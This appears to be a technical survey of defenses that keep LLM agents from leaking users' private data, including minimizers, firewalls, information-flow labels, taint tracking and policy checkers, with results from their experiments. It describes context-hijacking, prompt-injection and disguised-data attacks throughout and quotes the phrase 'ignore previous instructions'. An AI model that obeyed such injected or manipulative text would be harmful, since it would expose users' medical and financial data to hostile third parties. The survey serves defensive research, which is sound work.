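AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues designed to stop context hijacking, splits the work between two language models. The minimizer receives the user's task and the data store, and selects the data that the task calls for. A conversational model then talks to the third party and receives only that selection. With t for the task, U for all the user's data and q for the third party's question:

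S = M(t, U)

answer = A(q, t, S)

M is the minimizer, S is its selection and A is the conversational model. An ordinary agent instead computes A(q, t, U). The question q does not appear in the formula for S, so nothing the third party writes can change the selection. Both models also follow a privacy directive, which in the main experiment was to share the information necessary to achieve the goal.

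For the dinner booking, S would ideally contain the name, phone number and allergies. The restaurant may still convince the conversational model that its kitchen has to check every dish against the guest's medications. But the model doesn't have the guest's medication information, so in the worst case the restaurant extracts the three items in S.

The minimizer first reads the names of the fields in the store, decides whether the user should reveal each one for this task, and gives a reason for each decision. It then applies those decisions to the actual records.

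Sometimes an honest third party needs something outside S. For example, a doctor's office might ask how much the user exercises when the user had mentioned only an appointment. AirGapAgent can pass such a request to the user, who may approve that one item. The name refers to this arrangement, since an air-gapped computer network is not connected to other networks and a person has to carry data across by hand. A manipulative restaurant can still try to deceive the user, but it can no longer get the data by persuading the agent alone.

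### The hijacking experiment

Gemini Ultra generated 20 user profiles with 26 fields each. The third party asked for every field in each of eight tasks, making 208 questions per profile and 4,160 in total. The agent had to choose between the true answer, two false ones and a refusal. The best-known results come from an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks, in which what is private is more obvious. The table shows the results for Gemini Ultra.

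| Questions | Agent | Privacy score, plain question | Privacy score, hijacking | Utility, plain question | Utility, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier subset | Ordinary | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Easier subset | AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Full set | Ordinary | 88.5% | 33.1% | 91.6% | 98.0% |
| Full set | AirGapAgent | 96.8% | 93.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |

Hijacking cut the ordinary agent's privacy score by about half but lowered the isolated agent's only slightly. Isolation reduced utility by about 8 to 11 percentage points, mainly because a cautious minimizer leaves out items the task needs.

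Gemini Ultra had also produced the labels the test counted as correct, which gave its minimizer an advantage. With GPT-4 in both roles, AirGapAgent withheld 86.8% of protected items under hijacking on the easier subset, compared with 31.4% for the ordinary agent. These models all date from early 2024 or earlier, so the low scores without isolation are weak evidence about current agents. The benefit of isolation should carry over better, because the agent cannot access data outside S, however good the manipulation is.

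### What the minimizer lets through

On the full set, the minimizer kept about 90% of protected items out of the selection. The privacy score was higher than that because the conversational model withheld some of the rest. The leak rate, counted by item, is the product of two shares:

leak rate = share passed on by mistake × share of those disclosed

Without manipulation, the leak rate was 3.2%, which means the conversational model disclosed about a third of the protected items it held. Under hijacking, the rate was 6.8%, or about two-thirds of those items. Hijacking still worked well on the conversational model, but the model held far fewer protected items to disclose.

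The minimizer withheld some kinds of data more reliably than others. It never passed on medications, religious beliefs or a social security number when they were inappropriate to share. But it passed on the user's exercise hours in 60% of such cases, their age in half and their name in 37%.

When Bagdasarian and colleagues had the agent answer in its own words, AirGapAgent's privacy score under hijacking fell to 84.2%. This probably understates its protection, because the score counts almost any answer other than a refusal as a failure. For example, the minimizer never revealed to the agent whether the user had a pet when sharing this was inappropriate, yet the agent scored only 30% on pet ownership. In the other cases, it must have guessed, made something up or refused in different words.

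A vague task description does more damage. When the researchers described each task only by its domain, such as health care or recommendations, the privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6% without any manipulation, and the minimizer kept out only 56.9% of protected items. For movie recommendations the privacy score fell from 95.7% to 50.0%, while for booking a table it fell only from 99.8% to 96.6%. People often give assistants vague instructions, and a minimizer that receives only the instruction has no other information for narrowing its selection. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this the "semantic boundary problem" and lists it as unsolved.

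Newer models also have trouble judging which details a task needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least personal data with which a model could still do its task. They started from the most heavily redacted version of a prompt and restored details until the answer was good enough. On ordinary chat prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the sensitive details and needed only a general version of another 8.6%. But when models had to predict which details were unnecessary, they tended to generalize details they could have removed. This is only indirect evidence about minimizers, because the test measured what a model needs to write a good answer, not what a restaurant needs to hold a table.

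The minimizer also has to read the whole store. If it runs on a company's server, that company receives the data withheld from the restaurant. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a specialized model on the user's device. The model scores each element on the screen from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for how much the task needs it. Software then removes the unneeded elements, replaces sensitive text in the rest with placeholders, and sends the result to the remote agent. If the user wants help answering an email, a login code in an unrelated notification never leaves the device. Yu and colleagues assume that the remote service does its job but collects whatever it receives, and they leave manipulation and injection to other defenses.

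### Making data less specific

AirGapAgent passes on a field in full or withholds it. An agent planning a trip often needs something in between, such as the city a family is leaving from but not its street address. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, built a data firewall that can make a record less specific. These are some of its changes for a family vacation:

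| Record in the store | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Full street address in Paris | Departure from the Paris area |
| Names, ages and jobs of the family | Two adults, one teenager and one child |
| A parent's medical checkups on June 10 and 12 | Not available on June 10 and 12 |
| The father's strawberry allergy | One family member has a strawberry allergy |
| Passport number | Nothing |

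The firewall is a language model between the data store and the assistant. When the assistant looks something up, the firewall receives the records and a set of rules for the domain, such as travel or insurance. It doesn't receive the assistant's query or anything the third party wrote.

Abdelnabi and colleagues placed it there because a filter on the assistant's replies would process text that the third party had already influenced. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a later check, which examines each tool call just before it runs and removes personal data the tool does not need. Developers can add such a check without changing the model, but the model will already have read the data.

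To produce the firewall's rules, Claude Sonnet 4 read transcripts of simulated conversations in which an assistant dealt with an honest company, and others in which the company tried to extract private data. It then wrote rules to permit the honest exchanges and stop the others. The travel rules are 109 lines long. A person can review and correct them in advance, whereas AirGapAgent's minimizer makes a new decision for each task. But the same travel rules apply to every trip, so they can't adapt to an unusual one.

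### Incoming messages in a fixed format

The same design has another firewall for what the third party writes. In one example, a travel company's agent recommends two Berlin hotels. It then asks for the name of the user's employer, supposedly to find a corporate discount, and for the user's usual travel budget. The message goes through three steps before the assistant receives it:

1. A language model converts the message into labeled fields, such as the price per night and the star rating.
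2. An ordinary program deletes every field that is not on a fixed list and checks that the remaining values have a permitted form.
3. The program replaces names with identifiers, so the Marriott becomes "hotel_1".

The request for the employer's name never reaches the assistant because the list has no field for it. The list does have a field for budget confirmation, so the assistant receives the budget question as a "yes" in that field, with no argument attached. A hotel named "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3".

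An attacker might manipulate the model in the first step, but whatever that model produces still has to pass the program's checks. These block persuasion and injected commands in text form, but not lies that fit the format, such as a false price. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that a false offer may be harder to spot without the sales talk around it. The approach also requires listing in advance what the two sides need to discuss. The lists for travel, real estate and insurance have 112 to 217 fields each, and open-ended work such as writing code would be much harder to cover.

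Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, the simulated conversations in which a company's agent probes a user's assistant. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in travel planning. The last column covers attempts to change the user's plans or misuse the assistant's tools.

| Protection | Extracting private data | Changing plans or misusing tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
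| Data firewall | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Fixed format for incoming messages | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The fixed format alone reduced privacy attacks at least as much as the data firewall did, even though the assistant could still read all the user's data. This suggests that most of these attacks depended on what the company's agent could say.

In the current version of the paper, the success rate of privacy attacks across travel, real estate and insurance fell from 84.7% to 10.2% with GPT-5 and from 72.9% to 16.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version reported that leakage fell from 70% to under 2%. Users whose profiles were not used to write the rules got almost the same protection. In travel planning with GPT-5, 9.1% of privacy attacks on them succeeded, compared with 6.4% of attacks on users whose conversations were used.

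The researchers examined every remaining failure and found no privacy failures in which manipulation had got around the firewalls. Usually the assistant had shared an appropriate kind of information in too much detail. For example, it mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving where the benchmark allowed only "high-risk adventure activities", though some users would not consider that a leak.

Manipulation still worked in some of the attacks on the user's plans. About three-quarters of the remaining failures outside privacy were cases of upselling, mostly in insurance. The company's agent offered products or add-ons the user had not asked for, and the offers passed the program's checks because they were valid entries in the fixed format.

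### AirGapAgent against a harder test

Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent to ConVerse, using GPT-5 to decide whether each item was relevant to the trip. Privacy attacks still succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the two firewalls.

| Kind of data | AirGapAgent adaptation | Two firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in general terms | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related but unnecessary | 66.7% | 4.2% |
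| Unrelated | 64.6% | 0.0% |

The researchers attribute this to the all-or-nothing choice, since a relevant record passes with all its details. That explains the top row well but not the bottom one, because a working minimizer would have withheld unrelated data. The more likely cause in the bottom row is the breadth of the task. The description covered activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, so GPT-5 could treat almost anything as relevant, much as Gemini Ultra did when it was given only the domain.

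The comparison also favors the firewalls, because they had a fixed message format that the AirGapAgent adaptation lacked and were tested on the two profiles their rules came from. Still, the data firewall by itself allowed only 29.3% of privacy attacks to succeed across all four travel profiles, so its advantage probably comes largely from how it treats the data.

### A separate environment for each app

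An assistant that connects to many apps usually puts their descriptions and data into one context window. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can send data to the wrong app without an attacker. In its example, a user tells a health app about recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma while booking an appointment, and later asks the assistant to book a flight to Paris. The travel app's description calls for any personal information the assistant has on record, so the assistant includes the user's medical history in the booking.

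IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance, context window and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which apps to use and holds the data they may share. Apps can't message one another directly. Ordinary software passes their requests through the hub in a set format, and the user approves the exchange of data. In the flight example, the hub proposed sharing the same medical details but needed the user's permission. When the user refused, the travel app received only the flight details and asked for the rest.

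The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran. If the user asked only for a summary, but a malicious email causes the email app to request a file from the user's cloud storage, the request doesn't match the plan and the permission dialog shows a warning.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on versions of the system with and without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, and the rest failed. The success rate with isolation is therefore between zero and 7.6%, depending on how often users approve a request despite the warning, which the experiment did not measure.

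This design limits how far an attack can spread but does not protect data inside an app. If the restaurant app holds the user's allergies and phone number, a manipulative restaurant can still get the app's model to reveal them. Wu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. Isolation between apps would therefore work best with a minimizer that decides what data each app receives.

### A gate on document retrieval

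In the designs above, a language model or a user decides at least part of what passes. Privacy Conductor, the gate that Thornton and colleagues built for organizations' documents, leaves both out of the decision. Many assistants answer questions by searching a document collection and adding the best matches to the context window. Privacy Conductor places its check between the search and the reading:

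1. The assistant sends a query, and the search returns only the identifiers of matching documents.
2. The gate looks up each document's label, which lists the roles that may read it, its level of sensitivity and the person it concerns.
3. It compares the label with the requester's role and assignments.
4. The system fetches the permitted documents and gives them to the model.

In a clinic, a doctor can read a patient's chart only if its label allows doctors and the clinic has assigned the patient to that doctor. The same doctor cannot read the chart when acting as an administrator, because the role of doctor applies only in medical work.

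Thornton and colleagues invented a clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, and ran the gate on all 2,520 person-document pairs. The gate followed the policy every time. This confirms that the software works, but not that the policy is right, because the test judged the gate's decisions against that same policy.

Writing labels by hand is slow, so one alternative is to have language models do it once, in advance. In a test of six models in seven configurations, the models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78% to 86% of documents. They were much worse at listing who may read each document, getting 23% to 80% of the lists exactly right. With these labels, the gate released 9 to 64 documents to people who should not have received them and refused 26 to 100 legitimate requests, depending on the configuration.

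One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each configuration labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a model can describe what a document contains, but the contents alone don't determine who should receive it. They suggest that models draft the descriptive part of each label and that an accountable person approves the list of readers.

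The same difficulty appeared in a test that used US court decisions about health privacy as the standard. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the courts' decisions in 87.8% of the 214 cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

The gate would need changes to work for a personal agent. In the clinic, the person who requests an answer also reads it. But a personal agent's user may see everything in their own store, so the gate would have to treat the restaurant as the recipient and give the agent only documents that restaurants may read. The gate also admits or withholds each document as a whole, so it would have to withhold a medical record that contains both an allergy and a diagnosis, and the kitchen would not learn about the allergy.

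### Data the agent must use but not share

A developer should assume that the third party may extract all the data selected for the agent. Harmless items can also reveal more together than separately. Abdelnabi and colleagues generalize each field separately, but a region, a family of four, a rare allergy and a need for wheelchair access could together identify one family. Bagdasarian and colleagues found that an agent could use an email address to guess a name or gender that the minimizer had withheld.

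Selection works least well for data the agent needs for its decisions but should not reveal. A tenant's agent has to know the highest rent the tenant can pay, or it may agree to too much. If the minimizer includes that limit, the landlord can try to extract it. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an assistant needs a user's spending habits to choose suitable hotels, and a price range can replace the full history. A range is less useful in a rent negotiation, where the exact limit matters. A program outside the model could hold the limit and return only whether an offer is acceptable. But if the agent passes on each answer, the landlord can work out the limit by making enough offers.

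## How does information-flow tracking work in an agent?

Information-flow tracking controls where an agent sends data by checking the data's labels whenever the agent calls a tool. A minimizer controls only which data the agent receives. A language model's output must carry the labels of everything the model has read, so one private record or hostile message can restrict all of the model's later messages. Most designs therefore keep raw data away from the model that plans the task and use ordinary software to pass the data between tools.

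### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores content under variable names and shows the privileged model only the names. Summarizing an email takes five steps:

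1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller does so, and the privileged model learns only that VAR1 exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the only model that reads the email can't send anything. The privileged model must not see the summary either, because it might repeat the hidden instruction. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

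The pattern is vulnerable because its variables carry no labels. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out a sensible plan but sends the document to the attacker.

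### Checking where a value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. A program that books a table by email might have three lines:

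page = fetch_restaurant_page()

address = ask_reader("Find the booking address", page)

send_email(recipient = address, body = "A table for two at eight, please")

The interpreter records that the address came from the page and that the page came from the open web. Before it runs the last line, it applies a policy, such as requiring a trusted recipient. An address from the user's contacts would pass, but this one doesn't, so the interpreter asks the user to approve the email. Each value's tags can also list who may read it, so the same check can keep the user's medications out of an email to the restaurant even when the address is genuine.

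The planner is given only the user's request, so its provider never receives the emails or records that the tools return. A smaller model running on the user's device can read them.

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before any tool has returned a result. It can't handle a request such as "do what the instructions in this file say", because it never receives the file's contents. Someone also has to write and update the policies. DeepMind's researchers report that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, but they don't consider prompt injection fully solved.

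### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, kept the usual loop, in which the model sees each result before it chooses the next step. Their system, FIDES, gives every message, tool result and argument a label with two parts: who may read the data, and whether it comes from a trusted source. Whatever the model writes takes the join of the labels in its context window, and ordinary software checks each tool call against two rules:

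- A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted context and trusted arguments.
- Data may go only to recipients who are on its list of readers.

Before FIDES shows the model a tool result, it checks whether the result would make the context's label more restrictive. If so, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user's store returns an allergy with the readers {user, restaurant} and a diagnosis with the readers {user, doctor}. FIDES puts each in its own variable. The model can then ask for a message to the restaurant that includes the allergy variable, and the message passes the check. The diagnosis is still in its variable, so it doesn't restrict the message.

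Sometimes the model needs a variable's contents before it can continue. It can open the variable, which adds the variable's label to the context, or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a restricted form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the answer's label, so a policy can let an untrusted "yes" influence an action but block untrusted text from influencing it. If the question is whether a restaurant has confirmed a table, the restaurant could still cause a false "yes", but it couldn't attach an argument for disclosing medications.

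The rules apply to persuasion as well as injection if the developer labels everything from the restaurant as untrusted. Once the agent has read a message from the restaurant, it can send medication details only to people on their reader list, however plausible the message was. Shim and colleagues expect their disguised requests to defeat FIDES, which they describe as leaving enforcement to the language model. But they didn't test FIDES, and in the published design, software checks every call, so the model can't skip the check even if a message misleads it.

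FIDES restricts the direct flow of labeled data into tool calls but doesn't provide full noninterference. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee impractical because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

They tested the system on AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, using GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded.

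| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 0 |
| All untrusted data stays in variables | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without the checks, FIDES failed 21 times because nothing stopped the model from opening an untrusted variable and acting on its contents. The zeros on the right show that the checks work when the labels are correct. The researchers ensured the labels were correct by marking as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, but a real developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The counts leave out cases they judged misscored or permitted by the policy. They also leave out attacks that only altered text, so an injection that distorts a summary can still get through.

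### Private data addressed by name

CaMeL and FIDES rely on the user's request being genuine and the planning model being trustworthy. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system that treats the prompt, the model and the model's provider as potentially hostile. GAAP's guarantee is narrower. It prevents private data from reaching an outside party without the user's permission, but a hijacked agent may still take the wrong action, such as booking the wrong restaurant.

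GAAP keeps private data in a store of names and values, such as "date of birth" and the date itself. It shows the model the names but not the values. Users are also supposed to refer to their data by name in requests, for example by asking "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" instead of stating their age. If a task needs an item that isn't in the store, GAAP prompts the user to add it.

In GAAP, the model can call tools only through a Python program that it writes. GAAP runs a taint analysis on the program, which marks each private value with its name and follows the mark to the inputs of every tool call. If a line of the program inserts the user's name into a greeting, the greeting carries the mark "name", and so does an email that includes the greeting.

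A permission database, initially empty, records which party may receive which item. Before a tool call, GAAP looks up every mark on the data that the call would send. If the database has no entry for an item and recipient, GAAP pauses the program and asks the user. It stores the answer for next time, unless the user allows the disclosure just once. The model's provider counts as an outside party, so GAAP needs permission even to show the model a file.

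Marks inside a program disappear when the program ends, but the data may come back later. For example, an agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and a week later another task downloads the airline's confirmation, which contains the number. GAAP therefore logs every disclosure and gives anything a service returns the marks of every item that service has received. In one case Stanley and colleagues examined, the user had let the agent copy a secret file into a remote database. When a later task was about to email results from that database, GAAP named the file and asked the user whether to share it with the recipient.

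The log covers only disclosures made through GAAP. If the user uploaded a file by hand, the log doesn't include it, so GAAP can trace the data only to the tool call that returned it and must ask the user a less specific question.

GAAP also needs to know what each tool does, and tool descriptions rarely include enough detail. Annotations supply two facts about a tool:

- **Who receives the data.** For email, this is the address in the message. Without the annotation, GAAP would have to ask whether to share all the user's files with everyone the email service can reach. With it, GAAP can ask about one file and one address.
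- **What the tool can return.** A food-ordering service may repeat the order but never the user's password, so its replies don't need the mark "password". Without an annotation, GAAP assumes that anything the service has received may come back.

Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets a program pass intermediate results to the model and request a second program. GAAP can therefore follow instructions in a file if the user allows the provider to see it. The second program inherits the marks on whatever the model has read.

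### A booking, call by call

Suppose a user asks an agent running in GAAP to book a table for two at eight and mention any allergies. The restaurant is dishonest, the permission database is empty, and the store holds the user's name, phone number, allergies, medications and bank details.

| Step | Marks on the data | What GAAP does |
|---|---|---|
| The program looks up three items | Name, phone number, allergies | Gives the values to the program, since nothing is leaving yet |
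| It sends the booking to the restaurant | Name, phone number, allergies | Asks the user, stores three approvals, sends the booking and logs the disclosures |
| The restaurant replies that its kitchen must first check the guest's medications | The booking call and the three items in the log | Adds these marks to the reply |
| The program passes the reply to the model | The same | Asks whether the provider may see this data, and the user agrees |
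| The model writes a second program, which looks up the medications | Medications | Gives the value to the program, but not to the model |
| The second program sends the medications to the restaurant | Medications, plus the marks on the reply | Finds no permission for medications and asks the user, who refuses. It stores the refusal and blocks the call |
| The next day, another program forwards the restaurant's reply to a friend | The booking call, name, phone number, allergies | Asks whether the friend may have this data |

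The restaurant's story leads the model to write a program that sends the user's medication list to the restaurant, but the story can't remove the mark on the list or add a permission. Even if the restaurant asked for the list in code or one letter at a time, the mark would follow it, because GAAP tracks where a value came from and doesn't search for its text. The user makes the final decision and could still be deceived, but the permission question names both the medications and the restaurant.

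An analysis that followed only the values sent to tools would miss an implicit flow, such as a request for "a quiet corner" that the program makes only when the diagnosis is depression.

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with GPT-5 and three planted instructions. The success rates below include only the tasks where an attack could apply.

| Planted instruction | Tasks to which it could apply | Success, unprotected agent | Success, GAAP |
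|---|---|---|---|
| Add the social security number to every tool call | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Begin every email with the user's phone number | 38.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Use the social security number wherever the phone number belongs | 10% | 100% | 0% |

They also tested a judge model that reviewed each tool call. It blocked most attempts at the first attack but none at the third, which disguised the social security number as an ordinary phone number. The judge approved the calls even though its context identified the number as a social security number. The disguise doesn't work on GAAP, which marks the value with its name in the store.

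The test is very small, since 10% of 20 tasks is only two. All three attacks were fixed instructions that didn't adapt after failing. The results can show that the software does what its designers intended, but the argument for GAAP depends mainly on its design. The prototype has roughly 3,500 lines of code, so people could realistically inspect all of it, which is Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor. They would also have to trust Pyre, the separate program that GAAP uses to analyze Python.

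### A checker on every write

GAAP can follow data line by line through a program, but many agents write their messages directly, which leaves no program to analyze. FlowSeal (Shim et al., September 2026) handles such agents by comparing outgoing text with the protected records.

Before the agent starts work, the owner or an automated process registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. This information can come from an email's sender field or a document's access list, so the agent's model doesn't have to judge what is sensitive. An interceptor outside the model then handles every tool call:

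1. When the agent reads something, the interceptor searches the result for registered records and updates its list of the records in play.
2. When the agent writes or shares something, the interceptor identifies the recipient. It lets the text through to trusted recipients and blocks it for forbidden ones.
3. For anyone else, it collects the protected records that this recipient isn't authorized to receive.
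4. It gives those records and the draft to a separate model, which answers "safe" or "blocked". The instructions are to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases a record.

The separate model never sees the conversation. It only checks whether a draft contains information from a protected record, such as a medical record, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. An ordinary judge model has to decide whether a disclosure is appropriate, which may depend on the third party's reasons, so a false reason can change its decision. To share a protected record, the agent has to request the owner's consent through a separate function.

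These are leak rates by item for the three attacks that Shim and colleagues designed, compared with the rates under the state machine prompt.

| Attack | State machine | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In each of the study's eight sets of attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of items leaked. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack, which had worked against PrivacyChecker, extracted nothing. The highest rate, 3.3%, came from conversations adapted from the ConVerse benchmark. In one of those failures, the agent revealed a health detail that was missing from the register, so the checker had nothing to compare it with.

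Shim and colleagues also removed parts of FlowSeal and repeated the shared-work attack. The prompt in this table describes how the system works and how the agent can request consent.

| Configuration | Leak rate by item |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% |
| Without the prompt | 8.8% |
| With a checker that always answers "safe" | 24.9% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% |

The interceptor matters most, but the 8.8% doesn't fit the researchers' claim that it stops whatever a deceived agent tries to write and that the prompt therefore isn't critical to security. In that configuration, protected data got past the interceptor and checker even though both were running. This is probably because an agent without guidance submits more drafts containing protected data, and the checker wrongly passes some of them.

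This is consistent with FlowSeal's formal guarantee, which holds only if the checker makes no mistakes. The guarantee therefore depends on a language model's judgment, though the model answers an easier question and is less exposed to the attacker. Shim and colleagues suggest an attack that spreads one fact over several messages, each harmless enough to pass the checker.

### Commands with unpredictable effects

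Some agents can also run commands on the user's computer through a shell. A single command can start other programs, open files and contact servers, so checking its text beforehand doesn't reveal everything it will do. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, monitors the command while it runs. Every file the command opens and every server it contacts adds a label. Flowsh holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command has finished and passed the check. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. It also stores labels with the files, so a copy of a confidential document is still labeled confidential when the agent opens it in a later session.

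The researchers tested Flowsh by letting the attacker dictate everything the model wrote as soon as a planted instruction reached it. With no human to approve or refuse anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attack runs, while all 51 attack runs succeeded in a permissive sandbox. Because the attacker already had full control of the model's output, these results don't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. However, the tests covered only 19 attack scenarios, and other commands might still expose a bug.

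### What each guarantee depends on

| System | Guarantee | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | Untrusted text cannot choose tool calls | The user's request and the controller |
| CaMeL | Every tool call satisfies a policy on the origin and readers of its data | The user's request, the planner, the tools and the policies |
| FIDES | Every tool call satisfies the policy on its labels | The same, and the labels |
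| GAAP | No private item in a tool call reaches a party without the user's permission | The tool annotations, the code analysis and the user's answers |
| FlowSeal | No text based on a registered record reaches an unauthorized recipient, unless the checker errs | The register, the tools, the checker and a separate defense against prompt injection |
| Flowsh | No file change or network request breaks the policy without approval | The labels on files and servers, and the computer outside the sandbox |

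Users can accidentally undermine a system that trusts their requests. If someone copies text from a web page into a request, the planner treats any instruction in that text as the user's own. GAAP's guarantee still holds in this case because GAAP doesn't trust the request. But GAAP doesn't protect private details that the user types into the request, which go straight to the model's provider.

Trust in the planner matters most when there is no attacker. Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, allows robust declassification, which means data may go to an unauthorized reader if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Flowsh's tests used the same rule. Costa and colleagues justify it by assuming that a disclosure from a trusted context is intentional, but agents often overshare without any outside influence. The rule would let an agent that has read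 only the user's request and records include the medications in its first message to the restaurant. Also requiring an authorized recipient would prevent this, but the agent would need approval more often.

Labels can also be wrong or too coarse. In the Flowsh tests, package repositories counted as trusted sources, so a malicious package in one of them would have counted as trusted. Flowsh also gives each server a single label, so everything on GitHub has the same one, whoever wrote it. Similarly, if a service is wrongly annotated in GAAP as never returning phone numbers, GAAP will lose track of any phone number it returns. Stanley and colleagues wrote annotations for 10 services and expect an open-source community to write and check the rest.

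GAAP's guarantee also depends on the user's earlier answers, because a stored permission lets a recipient receive an item for any purpose. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so Prudentia asks users about the individual tool call instead of letting them remove restrictions on private data in advance.

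## Why do fixed rules struggle when appropriate sharing depends on context?

Minimizers, permissions and labels all rely on decisions made before a third party asks for the data. The main argument against relying on such decisions comes from contextual integrity. If the right recipient of a fact depends on the situation, an agent following rules fixed in advance will sometimes withhold what it should share and release what it shouldn't. The argument has three premises: some relevant facts emerge only during the task, nobody knows enough to write the rules well, and rules apply to items of data while privacy norms concern what the data means.

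### Facts that emerge during the task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book an appointment to have a mole removed. A minimizer gives the agent only the user's name, date of birth and insurance number. The receptionist then asks whether the patient takes blood thinners, because the doctor would have to prepare for bleeding. The user takes one but never thought to mention it. The agent should answer, but it doesn't have the medication list.

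A broader rule that lets medical offices see the user's medications would solve this case, but it would also disclose the user's antidepressants to an optician whose form asks for "all current medications". A minimizer with good medical knowledge might have anticipated the question about blood thinners, but it could not anticipate every reasonable question from every office.

Travel raises a different difficulty, because later steps depend on earlier answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues designed travel tasks as chains of goals (g) and conditions (c):

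g₁, then g₂ if c₁ holds, then g₃ if c₂ holds, and so on

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, then a guided hike if at least €300 is left, then a restaurant dinner if the hike ends by six. The hiking guide should know about the user's asthma, and the restaurant should know about their peanut allergy. If less than €300 is left after the hotel, neither needs this information. An agent that shared all the details at the start would have disclosed the asthma and the allergy unnecessarily.

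This shows that a single selection at the start isn't enough, but a system could make a new selection at each step. Once the hotel is booked, ordinary software can check the remaining budget, and a minimizer can select data for the hike alone. A dishonest travel company could quote a low hotel price to get the agent to that step, but it couldn't change what data the step releases. The question about blood thinners is harder because it doesn't correspond to any step in the plan.

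### Who can write the policy?

A phone app developer can list all the necessary permissions in advance, but an agent has no one in an equivalent position. Three parties could write the rules instead, though each lacks something.

| Writer | Knows | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | The tools and what common tasks involve | The user's contacts, preferences and current task |
| User | Their own relationships, preferences and reasons | Time, and a clear view of what each tool call reveals |
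| A model, for each task | The request, the tools and common social norms | Whatever it can't safely read, and the user's unstated preferences |

Stanley and colleagues gave GAAP no default permissions because users store different data, deal with different recipients and vary in how freely they share. GAAP therefore asks the user, who knows these things best. But it interrupted the user 39 times over 20 tasks, even though it remembered earlier answers. People also approve things they don't understand, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the weaknesses behind two of the eleven real attacks it covers.

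### A new policy for every task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed having a model write the policy. Their system, Conseca, works in four steps:

1. The user makes a request.
2. A policy model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, which an attacker could have written.
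3. It writes constraints on each type of tool call and gives a reason for each constraint in plain English, which a person can check.
4. A separate planning model, which can read everything, proposes actions. Ordinary software blocks any action that breaks a constraint and returns the reason to the planner.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require deletion.

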